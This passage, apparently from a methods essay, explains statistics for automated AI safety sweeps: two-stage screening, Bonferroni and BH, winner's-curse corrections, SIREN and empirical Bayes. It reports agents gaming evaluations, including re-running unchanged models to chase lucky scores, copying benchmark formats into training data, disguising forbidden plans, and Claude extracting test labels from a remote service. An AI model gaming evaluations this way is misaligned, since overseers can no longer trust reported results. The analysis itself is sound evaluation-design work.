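The two stages must be independent, or the team must calculate error rates conditional on how it selected the candidates, as *Analysis of error control in large scale two-stage multiple hypothesis testing* (2017) explains. Geneticists sometimes screen and test on the same people, using two statistics that are independent when the null is true. *Two-Stage Penalized Regression Screening to Detect Biomarker-Treatment Interactions in Randomized Clinical Trials* (2020) cites a 2012 proof that dividing α by the number of shortlisted candidates is then enough.

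*Two-Stage Testing in a high dimensional setting* (2024) warns that it is not enough for each test statistic to be independent of each screening statistic separately. Suppose two candidates each pass or fail screening independently with equal probability, and a third candidate gets a lucky test result exactly when those two outcomes match. Neither outcome alone predicts the third candidate's test result, but a screen that uses both can select that candidate when its result will be lucky. Testing on prompts that were not used in screening avoids this problem because those prompts are independent of the entire screen.

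### Splitting the benchmark or collecting more prompts

A team with only 1,000 prompts could screen on 500 and confirm on the other 500, but in the running example this finds 7% of all real improvements, compared with 15% for Bonferroni on the unsplit benchmark. The standard error on each half is 1.41 points, so a real 3-point improvement is 2.1 standard errors above zero instead of 3. About 68 real improvements and 95 nulls pass the screen. Bonferroni's cutoff for these 163 candidates is 3.4 standard errors, and about 10% of the surviving real improvements exceed it on the other half.

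Changing the screening cutoff barely helps. Using 300 prompts for the screen and 700 for the confirmation raises the share to 9%, still below 15%. *Valid F-screening in linear regression* (2025) similarly found that a test of whether any of several variables matters had substantially more power on all the data than on half.

*Cross-screening in observational studies that test many hypotheses* (2017) recovers some of the loss by using each half of the data to choose the tests for the other. The team runs both analyses at 2.5% and accepts a candidate that passes either. In the running example, this also finds about 9%. The method's developers add that related observations must stay together when the team splits the data. Prompts written from the same template should therefore all go in the same half, or the confirmation would partly repeat the screen.

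Splitting the data still makes sense when the agents have adapted to the prompts, because the 15% figure assumes valid p-values and that adaptation can make them invalid. But the team must set the confirmation half aside before the search begins.

Suppose the team instead screens on all 1,000 prompts and then tests each of the 186 survivors on 3,000 new ones. The standard error falls to 0.58 points, so Bonferroni requires a gain of only 2 points. About 96% of the surviving real improvements pass, which is 87% of all real improvements. The expected number of false discoveries is about 0.03.

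This adds 558,000 evaluations to the original sweep, an increase of 28%. If the team had spread the same total evenly across all candidates, each would have answered about 1,280 prompts, and Bonferroni would have found only 25% of the real improvements. The survivors can all answer the same 3,000 prompts.

Confirming with BH takes even fewer evaluations. With 1,000 new prompts for each candidate that passed the screen, BH at 5% would find about 76 real improvements and two false ones, for 9% more evaluations. On the original sweep, BH found 50 real improvements.

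### Dividing a fixed budget

The table divides the original budget of 2 million evaluations in different ways, using Bonferroni for the final test.

| Screening prompts per candidate | Screening level | Candidates on the shortlist | New prompts per shortlisted candidate | Real improvements found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 20% | 459 | 3,050 | 74 |
| 600 | 8% | 234 | 3,420 | 80 |
| 900 | 1% | 89 | 2,250 | 62 |
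| 1,000 | No screen | – | – | 15 |

A short screen has to be lenient, or it would discard too many real improvements. A longer screen can be stricter, but it leaves less data for the confirmation. The exact length isn't critical, since every two-stage design in the table finds at least four times as many real improvements as the single test.

Geneticists have studied this problem because measuring hundreds of thousands of genetic markers in thousands of people used to be very expensive. Designers usually choose the significance levels and the number of people in each stage to minimize the cost of reaching a given power, according to *Methodological Issues in Multistage Genome-Wide Association Studies* (2010) and Stanhope and Skol's *Improved Minimum Cost and Maximum Power Two Stage Genome-Wide Association Study Designs* (2012). The 2010 review treats a two-stage study as a set of sequential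 tests, one per marker, each of which can stop early for futility if the marker looks too weak to pursue.

Safety sweeps can stop early in the same way. Suppose the agents pause after 250 screening prompts and drop every candidate that scores no better than the baseline. This removes half the nulls and 7% of the real improvements. The agents then finish the 1,000-prompt screen for the remaining candidates and test those that pass on 3,000 new prompts. This finds about 83 real improvements with only 1.8 million evaluations.

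The team can also drop weak candidates during the confirmation, but it must count them as failures. If it started with 186 candidates, the cutoff stays at 0.05/186 even if only 50 remain at the end.

### Combining the two stages

A confirmation that uses only new data ignores the screening results, so it treats a candidate that barely passed the screen the same as one that passed easily. Skol and colleagues (2006), in *Joint analysis is more efficient than replication-based analysis*, compared this method with a joint analysis, which combines the data from both stages for each genetic marker that passed the screen. The joint analysis needed a stricter significance level because it reused the screening data, but it almost always had more power, even when effect sizes differed between stages.

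The simplest version combines the data from both stages and applies a Bonferroni correction for the original number of tests. *Two-stage analyses of sequence variants in association with quantitative traits* does this with 3,205 genes, citing Skol and colleagues' finding that the method approximately preserves the error rate. *Joint analysis of case-parents trio and unrelated case-control designs* used a simulated arthritis dataset with 9,187 markers and found that joint analysis identified more markers near the major genes, even with a slightly stricter cutoff.

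The next table applies both approaches to the 186 survivors in the running example. The combined test uses the full sweep's cutoff of 4.06 standard errors.

| New prompts per survivor | Extra evaluations | Real improvements found, new data only | Real improvements found, both stages combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5% | 8 | 35 |
| 1,000 | 9% | 29 | 57 |
| 2,000 | 19% | 71 | 83 |
| 3,000 | 28% | 87 | 90 |

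Combining the stages helps most when new prompts are scarce, but it requires valid screening p-values. Unlike genetic markers, an agent's candidates change in response to earlier results, which can make those p-values invalid. For example, the earlier candidate built from 20 lucky changes scored 3.75 standard errors above the baseline with no true effect. With 1,000 new prompts, it would pass the combined test about 2.4% of the time, compared with 0.03% for a confirmation on new data alone. The team should combine the stages only if the agents proposed their candidates without seeing results from the screening prompts.

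### Retraining with new seeds

Testing on new prompts shows whether a particular trained model works, but not whether the training method reliably produces models that do. That is the right test if the team will deploy that exact model. To claim that the intervention works in general, the team also has to rule out a lucky training run.

Suppose the true unsafe rate varies across retraining seeds with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. A null intervention can then produce a model that really is a point or two safer, and this advantage will persist however many new prompts are tested. In the running example, 233 null interventions would pass the screen instead of 95, and about 40 of them would also pass a Bonferroni confirmation on 3,000 new prompts.

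If the team retrained each shortlisted candidate once before the confirmation, about eight nulls would still pass, because the new training run can also be lucky. The test needs to treat variation between training runs as noise. If the prompts contribute a standard error of σₚ and training runs have a standard deviation of σₛ, the standard error of the average over r runs on the same prompts is at most

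√(σₚ² + σₛ²/r)

With five runs, this is √(0.33 + 1/5) = 0.73 points, and about 69% of the shortlisted real improvements would pass, compared with 83% with ten runs. The estimate of σₛ from five runs of one candidate is rough, which matters at such a strict cutoff. If training noise is similar across candidates, the team can pool the estimates from the whole shortlist.

Retraining all 316 shortlisted candidates five times would take 1,580 training runs, almost as many as the original sweep. Testing the existing models on new prompts first, then retraining only the 110 or so that pass, requires fewer runs. Testing the retrained models then requires another set of unused prompts.

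The same problem affects claims about how to run a search. Chen and colleagues removed parts of their agents' research environment one at a time. Removing the forum where agents shared results lowered the best score by about six percentage points, and removing the literature review lowered it by nearly nine. But each result came from a single run, and repeating a run under the same conditions changed the score by more than either removal did, so they describe the differences as suggestive.

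### What makes confirmation data stale

Confirmation prompts lose their value when their results influence which candidates the team tests on them next. If a candidate narrowly fails and an agent revises it, the revised version needs new prompts. A second sweep also needs new prompts if its agents know which candidates passed the first confirmation. If the team reuses the old prompts, it has to correct for what the agents could have learned from the earlier results, as REUSE does.

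Choosing between finalists also introduces bias, because the highest score tends to overstate the winner's effect. If three candidates are equally good, the highest score will be about 0.85 standard errors too high on average. The team can still use the scores to choose, but to estimate the winner's effect it needs either other data, which can give an unbiased estimate, or a method that corrects the original estimate.

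Adding prompts after a candidate narrowly fails confirmation gives an intervention with no effect another chance to pass, unless the team planned an anytime-valid test. Leaking the confirmation data is worse, because an agent that has seen the prompts or their answers can train on them. Anthropic reports that it recently learned that Claude can cheat by extracting test labels from a remote service. Chen and colleagues kept their confirmation data under a separate user account, and the operating system prevented the agents from reading it.

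### The automated alignment study

Chen and colleagues used a version of this design in a study published in August 2026. For each of ten alignment failures, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed method was limited to about 30 minutes of training on one GPU, using an open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The researchers used three kinds of safety evaluation.

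| Evaluation | What the agents learned | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Three to five benchmarks per failure | Scores, but no test examples | Rank every method |
| One held-out benchmark per failure | Nothing | Choose the reported method from the leaders |
| Petri audits | Nothing | Test the chosen method |

Petri, the automated auditor that also scored the study's week-long runs, gives ratings from 1 to 10, with higher scores worse. On each optimized benchmark, a method's score was the fraction it closed of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. The agents maximized the geometric mean of these fractions, which was zero if any benchmark failed to improve. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly reduced general ability.

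Agents can overfit a benchmark even if they never see its examples, contrary to what Chen and colleagues argue. They can identify lucky changes from scores alone, as the candidate built from 20 such changes showed. The held-out benchmark and the audits are therefore necessary.

Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap on the optimized benchmarks. For deception, the figure was 82% in the main run and averaged 85% over several runs, so the result did not depend on one lucky search. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that each run's figure is still biased upwards because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

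This also affects the comparison with human researchers, who proposed only about four ideas per failure. If every idea were equally good and every score equally noisy, the highest of 150 scores would still exceed the highest of four by about 1.6 standard errors.

The held-out results are more convincing. For each of the ten failures, the top method on the optimized benchmarks also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. If each method were equally likely to help or harm, all ten would beat it about once in 1,000 attempts. The researchers did not use the held-out benchmark to choose these methods, so how they were chosen can't explain the result. This is good evidence that the methods worked as a group, but not that each one did.

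In the Petri audits, the chosen methods were safer than the untrained model for almost every failure and conversation length. The same was true when the researchers repeated the training on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. For deception, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 5.7 over 100 audits. If the untrained model's rating was about as precise as the trained model's, the difference is roughly four standard errors, above the 2.6 that a Bonferroni correction for ten tests would require.

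An audit is a stricter test than new prompts from the same benchmarks because it also checks whether a gain carries over to a different kind of evaluation. But a failed audit would be harder to interpret, since the original gain might have been due to chance or a real improvement limited to the benchmarks.

The audits also suggest that the final ranking mattered little. For deception, a method near the middle of the leaderboard had a Petri rating of 5.4, about the same as the winner's 5.7. For prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document hijack a model, a mid-ranked method lowered the rating from 7.8 to 2.5, and the winner lowered it only slightly further, to 2.1. The researchers suggest that the benchmarks or the small models may have reached their limits, or that steady progress only looks flat on this scale. Picking the highest of many noisy scores would also produce a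 similar pattern. Four methods for each of two failures are too few to tell these explanations apart.

The capability check was much weaker. Scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Every method still passed, because the check could only detect losses of about 11 to 13 points. But ten drops out of ten are as unlikely by chance as ten improvements out of ten. A confirmation should therefore include a non-inferiority test of capability on new questions.

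Some of the study's other experiments had no separate final test. Agents optimized Petri scores directly in the week-long runs on larger models and in an experiment where Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best of more than 50 attempts in the Opus 4.8 experiment closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The 65% may be too high because it is the best of many scores on the metric the agent was optimizing.

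### Re-running an unchanged model

Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for cheating, and 26 of those were re-runs of an unchanged model. One agent called the process "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model, which makes replication the rational move". In most of the other cases, the agent copied a benchmark's format into the training data or disguised a forbidden plan. Only one flagged method reached the top three on its leaderboard. It was a lucky re-run of a method that already worked, and the researchers did not include it among their reported methods.

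The agent's reasoning is correct if the leaderboard keeps each model's best score. Suppose half the variance in the running example comes from random differences between runs on the same prompts. The best of ten runs then scores about 1.1 points too high on average, and an intervention with no effect has about a 25% chance of passing an uncorrected 5% test, instead of 5%.

Counting every run as a separate test removes this advantage. The Bonferroni correction divides the cutoff by ten, so an intervention with no effect again has at most a 5% chance of passing at least once. This is stricter than necessary because the runs share the same prompts.

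Averaging the runs is usually better. The average of ten runs has the same expected value as a single score, and it reduces the standard error from 1 point to 0.74. But the number of runs must be fixed in advance, because an agent that re-runs a model once only when its first score is below average would still gain about 0.14 points on average. The evaluator can prevent this by deciding how many times to run each model and publishing only the average.

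## Estimating how good the winning candidate really is

Rejecting the null hypothesis shows that a candidate improves the metric, but not by how much, and the size of the gain can affect what happens next. Suppose a developer will release a model only if its unsafe rate falls from 20% to below 15%. In the running example, the highest-scoring of the 2,000 candidates shows an average gain of 5.5 points, which suggests an unsafe rate of 14.5%. That candidate is almost certainly a real improvement, but every real improvement in the example lowers the unsafe rate by only 3 points, so the true rate is 17%.

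This upward bias is called the *winner's curse*. A team with no unused prompts for a fresh estimate has to correct the bias using the same data it used to pick the winner.

### How selection inflates a measured gain

A candidate with a true gain of μ produces measured gains that follow a bell curve centred on μ. If the team reports only gains above a cutoff c, the reported gains follow the part of the curve above c, which is a *truncated normal distribution*. In units of one standard error, their average is

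average reported gain = μ + φ(c − μ) / [1 − Φ(c − μ)]

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area to the left of a point. The denominator is the test's power. The numerator is the average error when rejected results count as zero, because the integral of t × φ(t) from any point a upwards is φ(a). The added term is always positive, so any cutoff inflates the reported gains.

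For a real improvement of 3 points under Bonferroni, c − μ is 1.06. The added term is 0.228/0.145 = 1.6, so the measured improvement averages 4.6 points among the candidates that pass.

| Procedure | Gain needed | Average reported gain, real 3-point improvements that pass | Average reported gain, nulls that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction, 5% | 1.6 points | 3.2 points | 2.1 points |
| BH, 10% | 2.7 points | 3.6 points | 3.0 points |
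| BH, 5% | 3.0 points | 3.8 points | 3.3 points |
| Bonferroni, 5% | 4.1 points | 4.6 points | 4.3 points |

A stricter cutoff therefore lets fewer nulls through but exaggerates the measured gains of the candidates that pass. Low power also exaggerates them. With 200 prompts, Bonferroni requires a measured gain of about 9 points, so the few candidates with a true gain of 3 points that pass have an average measured gain of nearly 10. With 2,700 prompts, where the power is 80%, the average is 3.2.

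Picking the single highest score distorts the estimated gain more than applying a cutoff does. An ordinary 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. In the running example, the top candidate's interval contains its true gain in only about 8% of sweeps, because it misses whenever any of the 100 real improvements scores above 4.96 points.

### Simultaneous intervals

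The simplest remedy is to make all 2,000 intervals wide enough that, with at least 95% probability, every interval contains its candidate's true gain. The winner's interval is then correct with at least 95% probability, regardless of how the team picked the winner. By the union bound, it is enough to give each interval an error probability of 0.05/2,000, which makes it ±4.2 points. A winner that scored 5.5 points has an interval from 1.3 to 9.7.

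These intervals are unconditional, and their width does not depend on the results. They are just as wide when one candidate is far ahead of the rest, even though luck then has almost no effect on which candidate is chosen.

### Intervals conditional on having won

*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) develops confidence intervals for the true effect of the highest-scoring candidate, which may not be the best candidate. The intervals adapt to the size of the winner's lead. If the experiment were repeated many times, they would contain the winner's true effect in 95% of the repetitions in which the same candidate won.

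If the measured gains are independent and the runner-up scored y, the winner's score follows a bell curve truncated below at y. For a true gain of μ, the probability that the winner scores at least x is

[1 − Φ(x − μ)] / [1 − Φ(y − μ)]

The lower end of the interval is the μ that makes this probability 2.5%, and the upper end is the μ that makes it 97.5%. The μ that makes it 50% is a median-unbiased estimate, which is equally likely to be too high or too low. If candidates share prompts or a baseline, the truncation point also depends on the correlations between their scores.

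Suppose that in each of two sweeps of 2,000 candidates, the winner scores 6 points. The runner-up scores 3.5 points in the first sweep and 5.9 in the second, which puts the second runner-up just one prompt behind the winner on a 1,000-prompt benchmark. The table includes the hybrid interval, explained below.

| 95% interval for the winner | Clear winner (6.0 against 3.5) | Near tie (6.0 against 5.9) |
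|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.0 to 8.0 | 4.0 to 8.0 |
| Simultaneous | 1.8 to 10.2 | 1.8 to 10.2 |
| Conditional | 3.9 to 8.0 | −31 to 7.0 |
| Hybrid | 3.8 to 8.0 | 1.3 to 7.1 |

With a clear winner, the truncation removes almost none of the curve, so the conditional interval nearly matches the ordinary one. The conditional interval is useless in a near tie, because even very low true gains fit the data. If the winner's true gain were far below 5.9, it would rarely win, but when it did, its score would almost always be just above 5.9, as the observed score is. The median-unbiased estimate is −0.8 points, although the top two candidates have p-values of about one and two in a billion.

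*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) explains this result with an equivalent test. The winner passes only if its p-value is less than α times the next smallest. In the near tie, the winner's p-value is 0.54 times the runner-up's, but a 5% test requires a ratio below 0.05.

Near ties are common in large sweeps. In the running example, the top two candidates are within 0.1 points of each other in about a quarter of sweeps. The average gap is 0.36 points, and at that gap the conditional interval for a winner at 5.5 points starts at about −5. More prompts help only if they separate the leading candidates. Andrews and colleagues stress that the gap between the best candidates relative to the noise matters, not the sample size itself.

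### The hybrid interval

The hybrid method of Andrews and colleagues limits how wide the conditional interval can be. It first calculates a simultaneous interval at a higher confidence level, such as 99.5%, and then calculates the conditional interval assuming that the true gain lies inside the simultaneous interval. The first step uses 0.5 percentage points of the 5% error allowance, so the second step is slightly stricter than usual. The result is never wider than the 99.5% simultaneous interval, which is ±4.7 points in the running example.

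In exchange, the hybrid method guarantees 95% coverage only on average over all the candidates that might win. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) notes that the method loses the conditional guarantee. If a weak intervention wins against a much stronger one, its score must have been unusually lucky, and its hybrid interval will often miss the true gain. This matters if a team wants reliable intervals for each intervention it might recommend, including unlikely winners.

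Andrews and colleagues applied these methods to a 2007 fundraising experiment with about 50,000 previous donors to a political charity. A third received a standard letter, and the rest received one of 36 offers to match their donation. The best offer raised $1.52 per letter and the second best $1.51.

| Method | 95% interval, dollars per letter | Median width in simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.83 to 2.20 | 1.88 |
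| Simultaneous | 0.40 to 2.63 | 3.08 |
| Conditional | −47.66 to 1.42 | 5.91 |
| Hybrid | 0.19 to 1.47 | 2.56 |

In 10,000 simulated repetitions based on the same data, 31 of the 37 letters won at least once. The ordinary estimate was too high in almost every repetition, by a median of $0.61. The conditional and hybrid estimates were too low by a median of $0.18, possibly because each offer had only about 20 donors, too few for the normal approximation to work well.

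Even with a clear winner, the hybrid interval is slightly wider than the ordinary one because its first step uses part of the error allowance. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) proposes a correction that avoids this extra width by concentrating on the winner and the candidates close to it. In *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026) instead add some randomness to the choice of winner. The choice then depends less on the exact scores, which leaves more information for estimating the effect. They report shorter intervals than existing methods, with winners almost as good as those chosen by score alone.

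### Intervals for a list of discoveries

A team that adopts many interventions needs an interval for each. Averaging the estimates over the list does not remove the upward bias. In the running example, the candidates that pass BH at 10% have an average measured gain of 3.6 points, but their true gains average only 2.7 because the list includes some nulls. Andrews and colleagues found the same problem when they simulated choosing the top third of neighbourhoods in each of 50 US areas, ranked by children's later income. Ordinary 95% intervals for the chosen neighbourhoods' average advantage almost never contained the true value.

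Benjamini and Yekutieli proposed a method for such lists in *False discovery rate-adjusted multiple confidence intervals for selected parameters* (2005). It controls the *false coverage rate* (FCR), the expected share of reported intervals that miss their true values, counted as zero when there are none. If BH selects R of m candidates, each interval gets a confidence level of

1 − R × q/m

where q is the target FCR. BH at 10% selects about 68 candidates in the running example. Ordinary 95% intervals would miss the true gain for about nine of them (13%), including all six or seven nulls. For an FCR of 5%, the confidence level rises to 99.83% and the intervals widen from ±2 to ±3.1 points. Only about 2.5% of them then miss.

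If q equals the BH level, the one-sided version sets each candidate's lower limit at its measured gain minus BH's cutoff, here 2.7 points, so every BH discovery has a lower limit above zero. The guarantee for one-sided intervals also holds under the positive dependence that a shared baseline creates.

FCR intervals widen as the list gets shorter. With one discovery among 2,000 candidates, they are as wide as simultaneous intervals. *Confidence Intervals for Selected Parameters* (2019) points out that simultaneous coverage guarantees average coverage over the selected candidates, but not the reverse. Controlling the FCR therefore does not guarantee the stated coverage for a team that reads only the top entry. In the running example, the ±3.1-point interval contains the winner's true gain in about 92% of sweeps rather than the intended 95%.

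### Why an agent's search rarely qualifies

Conditional and hybrid intervals require a precise selection rule, because the truncation point depends on which other results would have led the team to choose the same candidate. For example, the team might report a winner only if it also passes Bonferroni. In the clear-winner example, this condition raises the truncation point from 3.5 to 4.06 points and reduces the lower end of the conditional interval from 3.9 to 3.6, so a team that forgot it would report too high a lower limit.

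Andrews and colleagues assume a fixed set of candidates and take the selection rule as given. A sweep can meet these conditions if the agents propose all 2,000 candidates before seeing any scores and a program selects the highest. In an open-ended search, the candidates that agents propose depend on earlier scores, so the set is not fixed. An agent may also weigh a candidate's score against its cost or simplicity without following a stated formula. Nobody can then calculate the truncation point from the final scores.

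Assuming a simpler selection rule than the one actually used can produce a wrong answer that looks convincing. The earlier candidate that combined 20 lucky changes scored 3.75 points, while each of the 40 individual changes scored at most 0.5. Because the combination leads by so much, its conditional interval is roughly 1.8 to 5.7 points, even though its true gain is zero. Simultaneous intervals allow for any choice among the 41 candidates, but the combination's interval would still exclude zero, for the same reason that Bonferroni accepted it.

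### SIREN: estimating performance from a frozen shortlist

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, avoid modelling the search. Their method, SIREN, starts after an automated search for better prompts or programs has ended. It requires a frozen shortlist and a separate pool of test items that the search did not use. It then works as follows:

1. Split the pool at random into a scoring half and an evaluation half.
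2. Score every shortlisted candidate on the scoring half and convert the scores into weights that add up to 1.
3. Score the candidates on the evaluation half and take the weighted average.
4. Repeat with new splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.

The weights come from the softmax function, which makes candidate k's weight proportional to e^(score/τ). A smaller τ puts more weight on the top scorer. The weighted average is the expected performance of a rule that picks one candidate at random, using the weights as probabilities.

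For the confidence interval, SIREN calculates how much each test item contributed to the estimate, both directly and by changing the weights. It then multiplies these contributions by random numbers 2,000 times to estimate how much the result would vary with a different pool of items. This *item-level bootstrap* does not rerun the search, but it needs weights that change smoothly with the scores. When the researchers simulated near ties, choosing the top scorer reduced the coverage of nominal 95% intervals to 89.8%, while softmax weights kept it between 93.7% and 96.0%.

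The main experiments used mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark. They searched for better prompts for 11 open models at four budgets, using random search and the prompt-optimization tool DSPy. The table compares SIREN with reporting the highest score on the same pool. Both are compared against the performance of SIREN's weighted rule, calculated from 100,000 random splits. The last two columns show how often each of the two approaches correctly indicated whether that rule beat the default prompt.

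| Questions and search method | Average error, highest score | Average error, SIREN | Correct verdicts, highest score | Correct verdicts, SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 points | −0.01 points | 21 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 points | −0.05 points | 33 of 44 | 43 of 44 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 points | +0.08 points | 15 of 44 | 42 of 44 |
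| Law, DSPy | +1.01 points | −0.20 points | 40 of 44 | 40 of 44 |

This comparison favours SIREN, because the reference is SIREN's own rule. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the other methods' errors partly reflect a difference between rules. They also compared each method with its own rule's performance on fresh data. The average absolute error was then 0.22 points for the highest score and 0.24 for SIREN, and both gave the correct verdict in 165 of 176 cases. Most of the gap in the table therefore seems to come from the different rules, not from the winner's curse.

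The difference is large because the experiments used τ = 1 with scores between 0 and 1. A candidate with 40% accuracy then gets only 1.1 times the weight of one with 30%, so SIREN's estimate is close to a plain average of the shortlist. Suppose a safety team has ten finalists, of which five lower the unsafe rate by 3 points and five do nothing. SIREN would estimate a reduction of about 1.5 points, but the top scorer on 1,000 new prompts would almost certainly be one of the five that work. Setting τ to 0.01 would give a candidate with a 3-point lead about 20 times the weight, but lowering τ also brings back the problem with near ties.

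SIREN's guarantee is also conditional on the completed search, so it covers the frozen shortlist and the chosen weighting rule but not how well another run of the same search would do. An agent that reads the results and proposes new candidates has restarted the search. Zhang and colleagues leave fully open-ended search to future work.

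## Shrinking estimates instead of correcting p-values

A conditional interval corrects the winner's score by modelling how the team picked the winner. *Empirical Bayes* methods instead use all 2,000 results to estimate how the candidates' true effects are distributed, then move each measured gain towards the values that this distribution makes plausible. Statisticians call this movement *shrinkage*.

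### Normal shrinkage

Suppose the true gains θ follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance τ², called the *prior*. Each measured gain y equals θ plus noise with variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the probability density of θ after seeing y is proportional to

exp[−(θ − μ)²/2τ² − (y − θ)²/2σ²]

The exponent is quadratic in θ, so the result is another bell curve. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives its centre, the *posterior mean*:

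μ + B(y − μ), where B = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

If true gains vary much more than the noise, B is close to 1 and the estimates barely move. If true gains hardly vary, B is close to 0 and every estimate moves almost all the way to the average.

The analyst can estimate μ and τ² from the sweep, because the measured gains have mean μ and variance τ² + σ², and σ² is known from the paired comparison. In the running example, the measured gains average 0.15 points and have a variance of 1.43, so τ² is 0.43 and B is 0.30. The estimate for a winner measured at 5.5 points shrinks to 1.8 points.

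That is too low, because the winner's true gain is almost certainly 3 points. The true gains in the example are either 0 or 3, so they don't follow a bell curve. The 1,900 nulls keep τ² small, and the formula applies the same B to every candidate.

### Tweedie's formula

A more general formula works for any prior g, as long as the noise is normal. Let m(y) be the density of measured gains across the sweep:

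m(y) = ∫ g(θ) × φ(y − θ) dθ

where φ is the bell curve of the noise. The slope of φ(y − θ) with respect to y is its height times (θ − y)/σ². Differentiating m therefore gives

m′(y) = ∫ g(θ) × φ(y − θ) × (θ − y)/σ² dθ = m(y) × [posterior mean − y]/σ²

and rearranging gives *Tweedie's formula*:

posterior mean = y + σ² × (slope of log m at y)

The prior no longer appears in the formula, and m can be estimated directly from the sweep's results. Where m falls steeply, many more candidates have true effects just below y than just above it, so a candidate measured at y is more likely to have been overestimated than underestimated. In the running example, log m falls by 0.58 per point at 3.4 points, so the shrunken estimate is 2.8 points.

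In 2011, Bradley Efron proposed using the formula to correct selection bias and named it after the statistician Maurice Tweedie, although *Local empirical Bayes correction for Bayesian modeling* (2025) notes that Dyson had published it in 1926. Analysts typically estimate m by sorting the scores into equal-width bins and fitting a smooth curve to the counts, as *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* describes for genetic data. *Two Modeling Strategies for Empirical Bayes Estimation* (2014) applies the formula to gene activity in 52 prostate cancer patients and 50 healthy men. The most extreme gene scored 5.29 standard errors, which the formula shrank to 4.09.

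*An Old Look at Empirical Bayes* (2026) points out that an estimate computed from the fitted curve is a posterior mean only if some prior could have produced that curve. A posterior mean never falls as the measured gain rises, but a badly fitted curve can give a lower estimate to a candidate with a higher measured gain.

### The chance that one particular candidate is null

The FDR describes a whole list. The *local false discovery rate* is the probability that a candidate with one particular score is null:

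local FDR at y = (density of null scores at y) / (density of all scores at y)

where both densities count candidates in the same sweep. In the running example this simplifies to

19 / (19 + e^(3y − 4.5))

The table compares it with the two estimates of the true gain. The third column uses the example's real distribution of effects, which Tweedie's formula would recover from a large enough sweep.

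| Measured gain | Chance of being null | Estimate, true distribution | Estimate, normal prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 points | 92% | 0.2 points | 0.6 points |
| 2.7 points (BH 10% cutoff) | 34% | 2.0 points | 0.9 points |
| 3.4 points | 6% | 2.8 points | 1.1 points |
| 5.5 points | 0.01% | 3.0 points | 1.8 points |

A candidate exactly at the BH 10% cutoff has a 34% chance of being null, even though only 9.5% of the list is null on average. The strong candidates bring the average down:

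| Measured gain | Candidates on the list | Share that are null |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 to 3.0 points | 15 | 25% |
| 3.0 to 3.5 points | 21 | 10% |
| 3.5 to 4.0 points | 15 | 2.5% |
| Above 4.0 points | 16 | 0.4% |

The local rate is the probability q in the earlier cost model. When r = 10, that model's limit is 9%, so a team would accept the candidate at 3.4 points but not the one at 2.7, although BH accepts both.

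In a real sweep, the team has to estimate this rate. About 16 candidates score within 0.2 points of 3.4, and that count typically varies by about four, so the estimated rate would mostly fall between 5% and 8%.

### Grouping interventions by method family

Agents might test data filtering, new system prompts and reward changes in one sweep, and one of these families of interventions may work far more often than another. A *hierarchical model* gives each family its own distribution of effects and assumes that the family averages come from a shared distribution.

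Suppose the 2,000 candidates form 20 families of 100. Two families contain 40 real improvements each, and the other 18 share the remaining 20. A candidate with a measured gain of 2 points has a 25% chance of being null in one of the two good families, but a 95% chance in one of the others. In those poorer families, a candidate needs a gain of about 3.4 points to bring that chance down to 25%. If the team adopts every candidate that is more likely real than null, it gets 70 real improvements and 12 nulls with a single distribution for all candidates. With separate distributions for the families, it gets 83 real improvements and 9 nulls.

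These figures assume that the team knows how often candidates in each family work. In practice the model has to estimate this, and small families provide little data. If family averages have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and so do true effects within a family, the model gives a family's own average a weight of 95% when it has 100 members but only 17% when it has one. The estimate for the first candidate from a new family therefore depends mostly on the results of older families. Someone also has to assign candidates to families before seeing any scores, because an agent could otherwise put a candidate that scored well by luck into a successful family.

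*Beyond Tweedie's Formula* (2026) extends the formula to use this kind of information. It replaces m(y) with the density of scores among candidates that share certain features, which could include the family, the agent or the round. How much an imperfect fit worsens the estimates depends on the error in the estimated slope, so the method needs enough candidates for every combination of features.

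### Adaptive shrinkage and the sign of an effect

*False discovery rates* (Stephens, 2016) assumes only that the distribution of true effects has a single peak at zero, so that small effects are more common than large ones. This is less restrictive than assuming a bell curve, but more restrictive than allowing any distribution. The method builds the prior from a spike at zero and a grid of bell curves of fixed widths, and estimates the weight on each. A penalty pushes the weight on the spike as high as the data allow, to avoid understating the share of nulls.

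The method takes each candidate's standard error as a separate input, so it can distinguish candidates that have the same p-value. A gain of 6 points from an intervention that changes 40% of verdicts and a gain of 3 points from one that changes 10% both give a p-value of 0.0013. But if every real improvement is 3 points, the first has a 39% chance of being null and the second has a 17% chance. Stephens cautions that this reasoning assumes effect sizes are unrelated to standard errors. An intervention that changes more verdicts may well have a larger true effect, and his software has a setting for that case.

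He also proposes a different measure of error, the *local false sign rate*, which is the chance of being wrong if forced to say whether an effect is positive or negative. If a candidate has a 95% chance of helping, a 3% chance of doing nothing and a 2% chance of doing harm, its local FDR is 3% and its local false sign rate is 5%. The second figure is more useful to a safety team because it includes harm. It is also easier to estimate. No amount of data can distinguish an effect of exactly zero from a minuscule one, so the share of exact nulls is always uncertain, whereas the direction of any sizeable effect can be learned from the data.

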